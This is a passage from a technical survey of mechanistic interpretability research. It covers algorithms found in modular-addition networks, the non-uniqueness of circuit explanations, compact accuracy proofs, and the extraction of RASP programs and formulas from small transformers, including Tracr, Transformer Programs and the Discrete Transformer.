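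McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, you can recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

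A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, but each frequency still sorts the numbers into rough groups. Frequency 14 puts 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 next to one another on the circle, so a neuron with that frequency is active for a run of such neighbours. Other frequencies give other groups, and the answer is the number that the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found growth at about this rate in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

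This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the shared algorithm is a template and not yet a program, because it doesn't specify how a network computes the groups. To reproduce a particular network's scores, code also has to use that network's formula, including any weakness on nearly opposite pairs.

### How many explanations fit one network

The rival algorithms discussed so far belonged to different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a single network can pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough that they could try nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, the "exclusive or" of two bits. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

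They first ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each sub-network's neurons as logic gates and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 536 per sub-network. In a second search, they started with just two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, and 159 got a perfect score, including matches for both algorithms.

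Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one reading in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

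XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so richer tasks may rule out more of them. But simplicity alone didn't narrow the explanations down to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. Tan, Maynard and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for transformers trained on real data (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

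Either formula for XOR will do if the extracted code will replace the network. The choice matters if people use the code to predict how an edited network behaves, and a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't show which formula is right.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm. Their method doesn't require them to state what the algorithm is. They make altered copies of each network by changing only parts that don't matter for the behaviour, and compare internal activations, allowing for linear transformations between them. The pair scores 1 if a network resembles its own altered copy no more often than it resembles the other network, and 0 if it always resembles its own copy more.

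To check the method on networks with known algorithms, they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two use counting. Networks made from the same program got high scores when compared with each other. Networks made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged only 0.01.

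Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. The low score between families fits earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two. The high scores within families suggest that an explanation of a small Pythia model could also apply to one nearly 18 times as large. However, the method doesn't return the algorithm, and somebody has to find the circuit in both models first to know which parts are safe to change.

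### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a network works to shorten proofs of its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest number in a list of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

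The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 20, 62, 63, the number 63 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 62 gets almost all the rest.

The most direct proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

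A shorter proof uses the fact that the network has only one layer of attention. Gross and colleagues show that it is then enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such list that can be made from a longer list's numbers while keeping its largest and last numbers, it is right on the longer list too. The work now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here, and only slowly with the length of the list.

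Even shorter proofs make more use of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume that the network always meets the worst member of that group. The guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks, get weaker as the proofs get shorter:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.31% |
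| Also use groups and worst cases | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows take the same amount of computation and differ only in how they handle worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the worst case of each part gives −10, because it treats y as 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. The better version separates out the average of one part before taking worst cases, which removes much of this error.

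### Why small errors weaken a proof

In these networks, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and the pattern for size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. An explanation based on size alone leaves out the weaker patterns. Their effect is small but not zero, so a proof has to allow for the largest error they could cause.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and ten unexplained terms can each change the lead by 1.5 points in either direction. If their signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 5, so the correct answer usually stays ahead. In the worst case, all ten terms reduce the lead, for a total of 15, and the correct answer falls behind. Unless we know why the terms cancel, we have to assume a total of 15 in the proof.

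The problem is worse for the attention scores because they come from a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Multiplying the matrices out first gives a much better bound, but a short proof is supposed to avoid this kind of computation.

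Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the difficulty would get worse in deeper networks. They suggest that estimating the typical case may help, though this would give up the guarantee. Their results do support using proofs to grade explanations. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds in networks where the pattern for size was more dominant, which made the explanation closer to the truth.

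### Proofs for addition and for reordering objects

Nanda and colleagues had described what enters the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip and colleagues filled this gap for networks of the pizza type. Averaging the two vectors gives the angle w(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double it. A known kind of integral does the same thing, with φ running once around the circle:

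∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve approximates its integral. In the network, each neuron contributes one rectangle, at its own value of φ. Yip and colleagues used this to calculate an upper bound on the MLP's error from its weights, without running it on every pair of numbers. For the four main frequencies, the bound was 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's size, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the gap to not knowing how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The bound applies only to the MLP's approximation, so it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly.

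In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did prove bounds on accuracy for a related task. The network is given two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and has to output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. One earlier team had proposed that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Another had emphasised that neurons give the same response to every reordering within certain families, called cosets.

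Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. The neurons rely on a small set of vectors, and a reordering only swaps these vectors among themselves. In an idealised network with exactly this structure, all inputs are equivalent, so one run is enough to check its accuracy. The proof must still bound the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. When they inspected those failures, they found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. Among the 55 networks without the deviations they had identified, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

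A proof based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The coset explanation could still be correct, since Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. But they also repeated the interventions that the earlier team had used to support the explanation, this time on a network where they knew it could not hold, and the results again favored it.

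## Ordinary small transformers translated into RASP programs

People worked out the algorithms for modular addition and for finding a maximum before any software could test them. Huang and colleagues automated much of this work for small transformers built like GPT-2. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs needed special transformers, either compiled from RASP with Tracr or trained with discrete variables. Their method, decompilation, works on a transformer trained in the usual way. It first rewrites the network as an equivalent but often enormous program, then removes as much of that program as it can while keeping the network's predictions.

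### Replacing layer normalisation

The components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, which suggests a program with a separate variable for each contribution. Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 rescales the stream x as follows:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β

The mean and variance are those of the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. Because the variance depends on the whole stream, changing one contribution also rescales all the others. The method therefore replaces the division with multiplication by a fixed number γ′:

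(x − mean) × γ′ + β

With the division replaced by multiplication by a fixed number, each contribution passes through separately, and the results add up. The replacement works if the divisor hardly varies. For example, multiplying by 0.5 gives nearly the same result as dividing by any number between 1.9 and 2.1, but no single multiplier is accurate for divisors ranging from 1 to 10.

There was some reason to expect this to work, because Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had removed layer normalisation from language models as large as GPT-2 XL with only a small loss of performance after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fit only the new constants at this step, without fine-tuning the network. If the predictions then change on more than 10 per cent of inputs, extraction normally fails.

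### A variable for every path

The translated program starts with two variables, which record the token at each position and the position's number. A head computes how strongly one position attends to another by multiplying information from the two. Each has a token and a position number, so there are four combinations, each with its own "select" line. Two "aggregate" lines then average the tokens and the positions that the head attends to. One line describes the MLP, five lines turn the available variables into scores for the next token, and a last line adds up the scores to make the prediction. A transformer with one layer and one head therefore becomes a program of 13 lines.

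Huang and colleagues prove that this program computes exactly the same function as the transformer if layer normalisation is linear. The program's length doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a formula for each dimension of the stream, and a single dimension rarely has a clear meaning.

The length does depend on the number of layers and heads, because a head in the second layer has to treat every variable from the first layer separately. At each layer, information can skip the attention heads or pass through one of them. H heads give 1 + H options per layer, so L layers give (1 + H)^L attention paths for each input variable. A model with four layers of four heads has 5⁴, or 625, paths per variable. GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads, has 13¹², or about 2 × 10¹³.

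The number of lines grows even faster, because each select line compares a pair of variables. In the network with four layers of four heads, 2,000 variables reach the last layer if each MLP has a separate line for every input. Each of that layer's four heads then needs a select line for every pair, for a total of 4 × 2,000², or 16 million. The table applies the paper's counting rules to two of its networks and to GPT-2 small, which Huang and colleagues did not try to decompile.

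| Network | Attention paths per input variable | Lines in the full program | Connections between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 4 heads | 5 | 56 | 37 |
| 4 layers, 4 heads | 625 | 16,201,616 | 532 |
| GPT-2 small | 2 × 10¹³ | about 6 × 10³² | about 33,000 |

### Pruning before the program is written out

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by using the method in the last column of the table. They start with the connections between components, as methods for finding circuits do, and give each connection an adjustable gate. Closing a gate ablates the connection by replacing what it carries with a constant. Training adjusts all the gates and constants together, with one penalty for changing the network's output probabilities and another for each gate that stays open.

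Closing one gate removes every path that runs through it. After this first pruning, the method expands the surviving connections into separate paths and prunes again. In a third round, it expands and prunes the pairs of variables that the select lines compare. It repeats the whole process with different penalties and keeps the shortest program that still matches the network well enough.

This order helps only if the first round removes most of the connections. GPT-2 small has few enough connections to start with, but if thousands survived the first round, the second could again have too many paths to list.

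A pruned program still contains learned matrices and MLPs. The method tries to replace each one with a named operation from a small library, and after every replacement it measures again how closely the program matches the network. For example, a matrix with large values only on its diagonal becomes "same token", and one with the diagonal shifted by one place becomes "previous position". If nothing in the library fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make the pattern easier to see. If nothing fits an MLP, the method collects sample inputs and outputs for a person to inspect.

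In the published programs, named operations replaced 34 per cent of the select lines, 30 per cent of the lines that produce scores and 19 per cent of the MLPs. The software produces the code automatically, but a person still has to interpret most of its operations from tables and heat maps. The match averaged 95 per cent both before and after the replacements, but it fell in some cases, including from 94 to 86 per cent for a program that counts from one number up to another.

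### The most frequent character in three lines

One task gives the network a string of letters between a start marker and a separator, and asks for the letter that occurs most often. The extracted program, slightly simplified, is:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that no select line survived pruning, so the head pays equal attention to everything so far. For the string "o b r o", there are six tokens up to and including the separator, and two of them are "o". The first line computes each token's share of the six. The second multiplies the shares of ordinary letters by 10,000 and gives the two markers a score of zero:

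| | o | b | r | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Score | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 | 0 |

The third line turns the scores into probabilities, and the score for "o" is so far ahead that its probability is almost exactly 1. The special rule for markers matters when the string has only one letter, because the letter and both markers then have equal shares.

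Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer network and a four-layer network. The full translations of these networks have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. The researchers also trained the one-layer network from ten random starts. Pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program. Unlike the graphs, the program does not record which head performs the operation.

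Shares are less convenient for tasks that depend on exact counts, since a share of one half could mean one token in two or fifty in a hundred. A four-line program for nested brackets solves this with the start marker, which occurs exactly once. The task allows at most four brackets to be open at a time. After four opening brackets, the marker's share is 0.2, the opening brackets' share is 0.8 and the closing brackets' share is zero. The opening brackets' share minus the closing brackets' share is four times the marker's share, so four brackets are open and the program forbids a fifth. But Huang and colleagues worked out this rule from sample inputs and outputs, and the line that applies it is still a learned function with no formula.

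Some tasks, like modular addition, produced more than one program. One network learned to copy strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not. After 3,300 training steps, it found its place in the string by comparing the current and previous tokens separately and adding the results. By the end of training, its MLP combined three consecutive tokens into one item, and the network compared those items instead. Its accuracy hardly changed between these two points.

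### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising in length if it solved at least 90 per cent of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They counted it as decompiled if a program matched its predictions on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

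This standard is stricter than it sounds, because one differing token makes the whole sequence a mismatch. If differences were independent across tokens and each output had 50 tokens, matching 90 per cent of sequences would require about 99.8 per cent agreement on single tokens.

The main results cover 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the network has to predict every symbol that may come next:

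| | Generalised in length | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These figures describe the best network for each task. Huang and colleagues trained networks with all 108 combinations of their settings and kept the one that generalised best. The eight successes therefore show that some ordinary training runs yield a network the method can decompile, but not that most do. When Huang and colleagues trained a counting network from ten random starts, only one generalised and the method decompiled only one.

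The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. The addition network solved only half of the problems even at the lengths it had trained on, so it may not have contained a correct algorithm to extract. MIPS extracted binary addition, but from a recurrent network that read the digits in pairs and had learned the task perfectly.

### Why length generalisation might predict success

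*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task at every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned this into a theorem about C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. If a C-RASP program solves a task, transformers trained on short inputs should learn to solve long ones too.

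The theorem applies to an idealised form of training. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, it shows that a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs eventually settles on one algorithm. It doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and no algorithm can calculate that length for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted part of the language, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that the required length can be exponential.

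Experiments with real networks mostly agree with the theory. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) identifies exactly which languages recognised by finite state machines have a C-RASP program. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols remained almost perfect well beyond that length if the language had such a program, and soon failed if it didn't. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but notes several open problems.

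*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) tested the original conjecture on hundreds of tasks generated from the shortest programs in RASP-L, the dialect that the 2023 paper used, and the results did not support it. The 2023 paper had relied on a few hand-picked tasks. Cheng's result counts against program length in RASP-L as a general predictor, but it doesn't contradict the theorem about C-RASP.

All of this work concerns whether a program for the task exists, but a network could generalise without using that program. Huang and colleagues set out to find the program a trained network uses. For copying a string of unique tokens, they extracted the program that theorists had expected.

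### When extraction fails

When the method fails on a network that generalises poorly, Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on a tangle of heuristics and contains no short program, not that the method is at fault. Two of their checks support this. They restored ordinary layer normalisation in the networks where the method had failed and pruned them again, and most still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six networks that were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed on long inputs, and looked for programs that matched them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. This worked for three networks, but for the other three the match stayed close to zero, so erratic behaviour on long inputs can't explain those failures.

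This explanation works less well for the five formal languages that the networks learned but the method couldn't decompile. All five networks were 100 per cent accurate up to 150 tokens, and the method failed on each one when it replaced layer normalisation.

One of these languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 in the depth-four program to a 3 gives a program for depth three. The characterisation in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* also places this language within C-RASP. Another of the five consists of strings of the letter "a" whose length is a multiple of four. For multiples of two, the extracted program finds the start marker and checks whether its distance from the current position is even. A program that checks for a multiple of four would need no more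 lines.

These programs solve the tasks, but the networks may solve them in another way. For example, a network might calculate with the division in layer normalisation, which the translation can't express. Alternatively, the network may implement a program that the method failed to find. The results don't show which explanation is right, though success at the neighbouring depths makes it unlikely that brackets of depth three are inherently hard to translate.

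Another language fits the view of Huang and colleagues better. Every string in it must end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s, and C-RASP cannot express it. They suspect their network did well only because the test strings were too easy.

Training from other random starts produced exceptions in both directions. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with identical settings:

| Task | Generalised in length | Decompiled |
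|---|---|---|
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Reversing a string of unique tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |

Extraction can also fail on a network that has almost learned the right algorithm. One copying network, saved before the end of training, copied 99.9 per cent of strings correctly at the trained lengths and 81 per cent at the longest lengths. Extraction failed on this version but succeeded once training had finished. The earlier version probably used much of the copying algorithm, since it is hard to see how else it could have copied four out of five of the longest strings.

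A successful extraction is much more informative than a failed one. The program comes from the network's own weights, and researchers can measure how closely it matches the network. Failure could mean that the network has no short program, that it depends on layer normalisation, or that the pruning search stopped at a poor solution.

### Why the method stops short of language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could express a whole language model. Each of their networks learned one task, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and many kinds of procedure from the same data. They also gave every position its own learned vector, as GPT-2 does, because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for that encoding. Many newer models encode positions differently.

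Some evidence supports the hope of finding short programs for individual tasks inside language models. Researchers have found induction heads in these models, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The extracted copying program uses the same mechanism, but nobody has yet used decompilation to extract it from a language model.

A large vocabulary would make such a program harder to read, even if pruning left only a few lines. A select line that compares tokens contains a matrix with one row and one column for every token. With 26 letters and a few markers, the matrix has about 900 numbers and fits in a heat map, but with GPT-2's vocabulary it has about 2.5 billion. A person could read that line only if a named operation replaced the matrix, which worked for about a third of the select lines in the small networks.

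## Transformers restricted to discrete variables

Huang and colleagues take a trained transformer as it is and try to recover a program from it. Another approach changes the transformer so that its parts correspond to lines of code from the start.

### Compiling programs into weights, and back again

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles programs written in RASP into transformers, mainly so that researchers can test interpretability tools on networks whose program is known because it was written first. One example program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". On "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

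Tracr works out which values each variable in the program can take and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It then turns the comparison with "x" into an MLP and the averaging into an attention head, and arranges them in layers. The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the share. The variables don't overlap, so there is no superposition. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation.

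A compiler can produce any number of pairs of programs and matching networks, which can be used to train a second network, a decompiler, to translate weights back into code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them and trained a decompiler on the results. On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of its outputs were identical to the original and 73 per cent behaved the same way. One harmless mismatch was between "absolute value" and "replace negatives by zero". The variable was a count, which is never negative, so both operations gave the same result.

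Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, tried the same idea on weights that were progressively less artificial:

| Weights | Networks in the dataset | Tokens of code correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed by a trained matrix | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Trained from scratch to imitate each compiled block | 71,000 | 60% | 0.0% |

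The datasets also shrank from row to row, which probably accounts for some of the decline. Baker's decompiler predicted all the tokens at once, while Thurnherr and Riesen's could use the tokens it had already produced, which may be one reason it got so many more whole programs right. Even the networks in the last row are tidier than ordinary ones, because each block had to copy the output of a compiled block.

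Success on compiled weights is therefore weak evidence of success on trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, and Baker points out that somebody could write fixed rules for reading them that would be useless on any other network. The arrangement broke down quickly when Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and penalised changes to any layer's output. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. It had begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so the source program no longer described it exactly.

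Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, and they doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. If they are right, a decompiler for language models would have no pairs of programs and networks to train on. Size is also a problem, since Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Later work has extended compilation but still starts from a program that somebody has already written. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops, and *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains compiled algorithms into an existing language model.

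### Training a network that is already a program

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps Tracr's layout, in which every variable has its own part of the residual stream, but lets training find the program. Each attention head learns which variables to read and a rule that pairs each value of one with a value of another. It then attends to the closest position that fits the rule. An MLP reads two variables and acts as a look-up table. Training adjusts probabilities over all the possible choices, then fixes the most likely ones. The resulting network converts directly into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

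The programs were more than 99 per cent accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks, although the inputs had at most 8 or 16 tokens. A Transformer Program also tagged names of people, places and organisations in real news sentences, scoring 76.1 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), compared with 70.5 for an ordinary small transformer.

The code was exact but not necessarily readable. A program for sorting up to eight tokens was about 300 lines long, and much of it consisted of rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 at positions near the start of the output and to a 4 at later positions. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

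Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, improved the training and made attention more flexible. Accuracy on one counting task rose from 67 to 92 per cent, although Friedman and colleagues had reported 98 per cent on the same task. The sorting program shrank only from 945 lines to 895.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* aims for much shorter programs. Its Discrete Transformer works with plain numbers, which a formula can handle more compactly than a table can. The residual stream at each position is a list of separate numbers, beginning with the input. An ordinary layer adds its output to the stream, but here each module appends one new number to the list:

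h′ = [h, o]

Earlier numbers stay unchanged, so nothing overlaps. A network with one layer, two attention heads and two MLPs turns one input number into a list of five.

Each attention head selects one number as the query and one as the key, and computes scores from these and the distance between positions. It must then attend to a single position, and it copies one number from there unchanged. Small MLPs do all the arithmetic. Each selects two numbers from the list and returns one number. The network's answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list.

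Choosing one number out of several is an all-or-nothing decision, but training needs gradual changes. The Discrete Transformer therefore starts with soft choices and hardens them during training by lowering a temperature from 10 to 0.1. The temperature divides the scores before they become weights. If two options have scores of 2 and 1, their weights at a temperature of 10 are about 52 and 48 per cent, so the module reads a blend and training can still shift it either way. At 0.1, the first option gets more than 99.99 per cent. The Discrete Transformer also adds random noise to the scores and uses a technique from Lai-Dang and colleagues that increasingly sets the weights of weak options to exactly zero. The error usually falls first, and the choices settle a little later.

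### From the trained network to a formula

To extract a program, the software first tests on validation data whether each attention head always attends a fixed number of positions back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Heads that fit neither pattern did not matter on these tasks, because later modules did not use their output or their contribution was tiny. For each MLP, the software records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression, which is much easier with two inputs than with hundreds. It then drops variables with very small weights from the resulting formula, traces the remaining ones back to the input, and simplifies the result.

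One task asks for the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Call the current bit x and the previous bit y. Both attention heads in the trained network fit the hypothesis "look one place back", so both return y. Symbolic regression gives this formula for the MLP:

m = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

The answer is a weighted sum of m, x and the two copies of y:

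−0.56m + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. Apart from small errors, partly due to rounding the published coefficients, this is x + y − 2xy:

| x | y | m | Answer from the extracted code | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

Unlike the code from a Transformer Program, this code approximates the network, because symbolic regression only fits the MLP's behaviour and pruning discards small terms. *Weights to Code* rounds the answers to whole numbers before scoring them.

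A formula can also fit every case without expressing the rule. For a running total modulo 3, the extracted program depends almost entirely on s, the sum of the previous total and the new number. Simplified, it is roughly:

0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53) + 0.155s

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 0.00, 1.01, 2.01, −0.01 and 1.00, which round to the correct remainders. No other sums can occur when both numbers are 0, 1 or 2. For s = 5 the formula gives about 1.3, but the correct remainder is 2. The formula fits only the five possible sums, and a reader could not work out from it how to count modulo 4.

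### Comparison with MIPS

*Weights to Code* compares the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 whole-number tasks. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfectly accurate on 20, and MIPS solved 21. Both methods failed on division by three, motion in a magnetic field and bracket matching. Only MIPS solved binary addition, on which the Discrete Transformer's program reached 99 per cent accuracy.

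These tasks suited extraction better than MIPS's full benchmark, of which MIPS had solved about half. They exclude rules that symbolic regression could not easily write, such as recognising palindromes. They also exclude the running totals and additions with larger moduli and bases that MIPS had failed to solve, so the results don't show whether the Discrete Transformer would handle them.

Some tasks also differed between the two systems. To compute a running total, MIPS's recurrent networks had to learn to store it in a hidden state. The Discrete Transformer can read its earlier answers, the last of which is the running total so far. Its program adds that answer to the number nine places back, which is the next input because the training lists all had ten numbers. With lists of twenty, the same program would fetch the wrong number, whereas a MIPS program loops until the input ends.

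Earlier answers help less when they don't directly show what the network needs to remember, such as the carry in binary addition, the remainder in division or the number of open brackets. This may explain three of the four failures.

The clearest advantage over MIPS is in handling continuous quantities. MIPS needs discrete hidden states, so it can't handle tasks such as an exponential moving average, which blends each new value with the previous average. *Weights to Code* adds five tasks of this kind, including free fall and a damped oscillator. The extracted programs had root-mean-square errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009.

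### How capacity affects success

For three tasks, *Weights to Code* varied the number of layers, heads and MLPs and trained each network from three random starts. Success had a sharp threshold. Below a minimum size every run failed, and above it every run produced a working program, but larger networks gave much longer ones:

| Task | Smallest network that worked | Lines of code | Lines with 4 layers, 8 heads and 8 MLPs per layer |
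|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1 head | 22 | 123 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 1 head, 1 MLP | 25 | 102 |
| Motion of a spring | 2 heads | 28 | 115 |

Most of the extra lines are redundant, as when several heads fetch the same number. A penalty on the weights of the final sum removes many of them. In networks with four layers, four heads and four MLPs per layer, it cut the sum program from 78 lines to 22 and the parity program from 85 to 42.

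On harder tasks, training can fail to find a solution even when the network has enough capacity to represent one, as also happened with Transformer Programs. For the parity of the last three bits, which MIPS solved, a small network with two-input MLPs failed, while one with three-input MLPs succeeded. Yet two layers of two-input MLPs should be enough in principle, because one MLP can compare the first two bits and another can compare the result with the third.

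### What the restriction costs

An ordinary attention head can average over a whole text in one step, as in the three-line program for the most frequent character, whereas a Discrete Transformer's head copies one number from one position. With two heads per layer, each layer can at most triple the number of positions whose values have been combined, so averaging 100 inputs would take at least five layers, unless earlier answers already carried a running total. *Weights to Code* acknowledges that such tasks may need more layers as the input grows. When it tested a running average, it went back to soft attention and added averaging to the list of known operations.

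The approach also does not directly explain existing language models, which have none of these restrictions. No setting turns such a model into a Discrete Transformer, so someone would have to train a restricted network to imitate it. Even if the imitation gave the same answers, it could compute them differently, because the restrictions influence which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, the Discrete Transformer normally uses its MLP to compute y + ReLU(x − y), but when *Weights to Code* removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

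Anyone who only wants to replace a network with code, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, can train a restricted network on the task from scratch. The restricted network would still have to learn the task, and the experiments with the Discrete Transformer used lists of ten numbers and networks of at most four layers. Forcing most weights to zero is a less severe restriction that keeps the ordinary operations of a transformer.

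## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from all dimensions of the residual stream and writes back to all of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The models otherwise resemble GPT-2 and predict the next token of Python code. Each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

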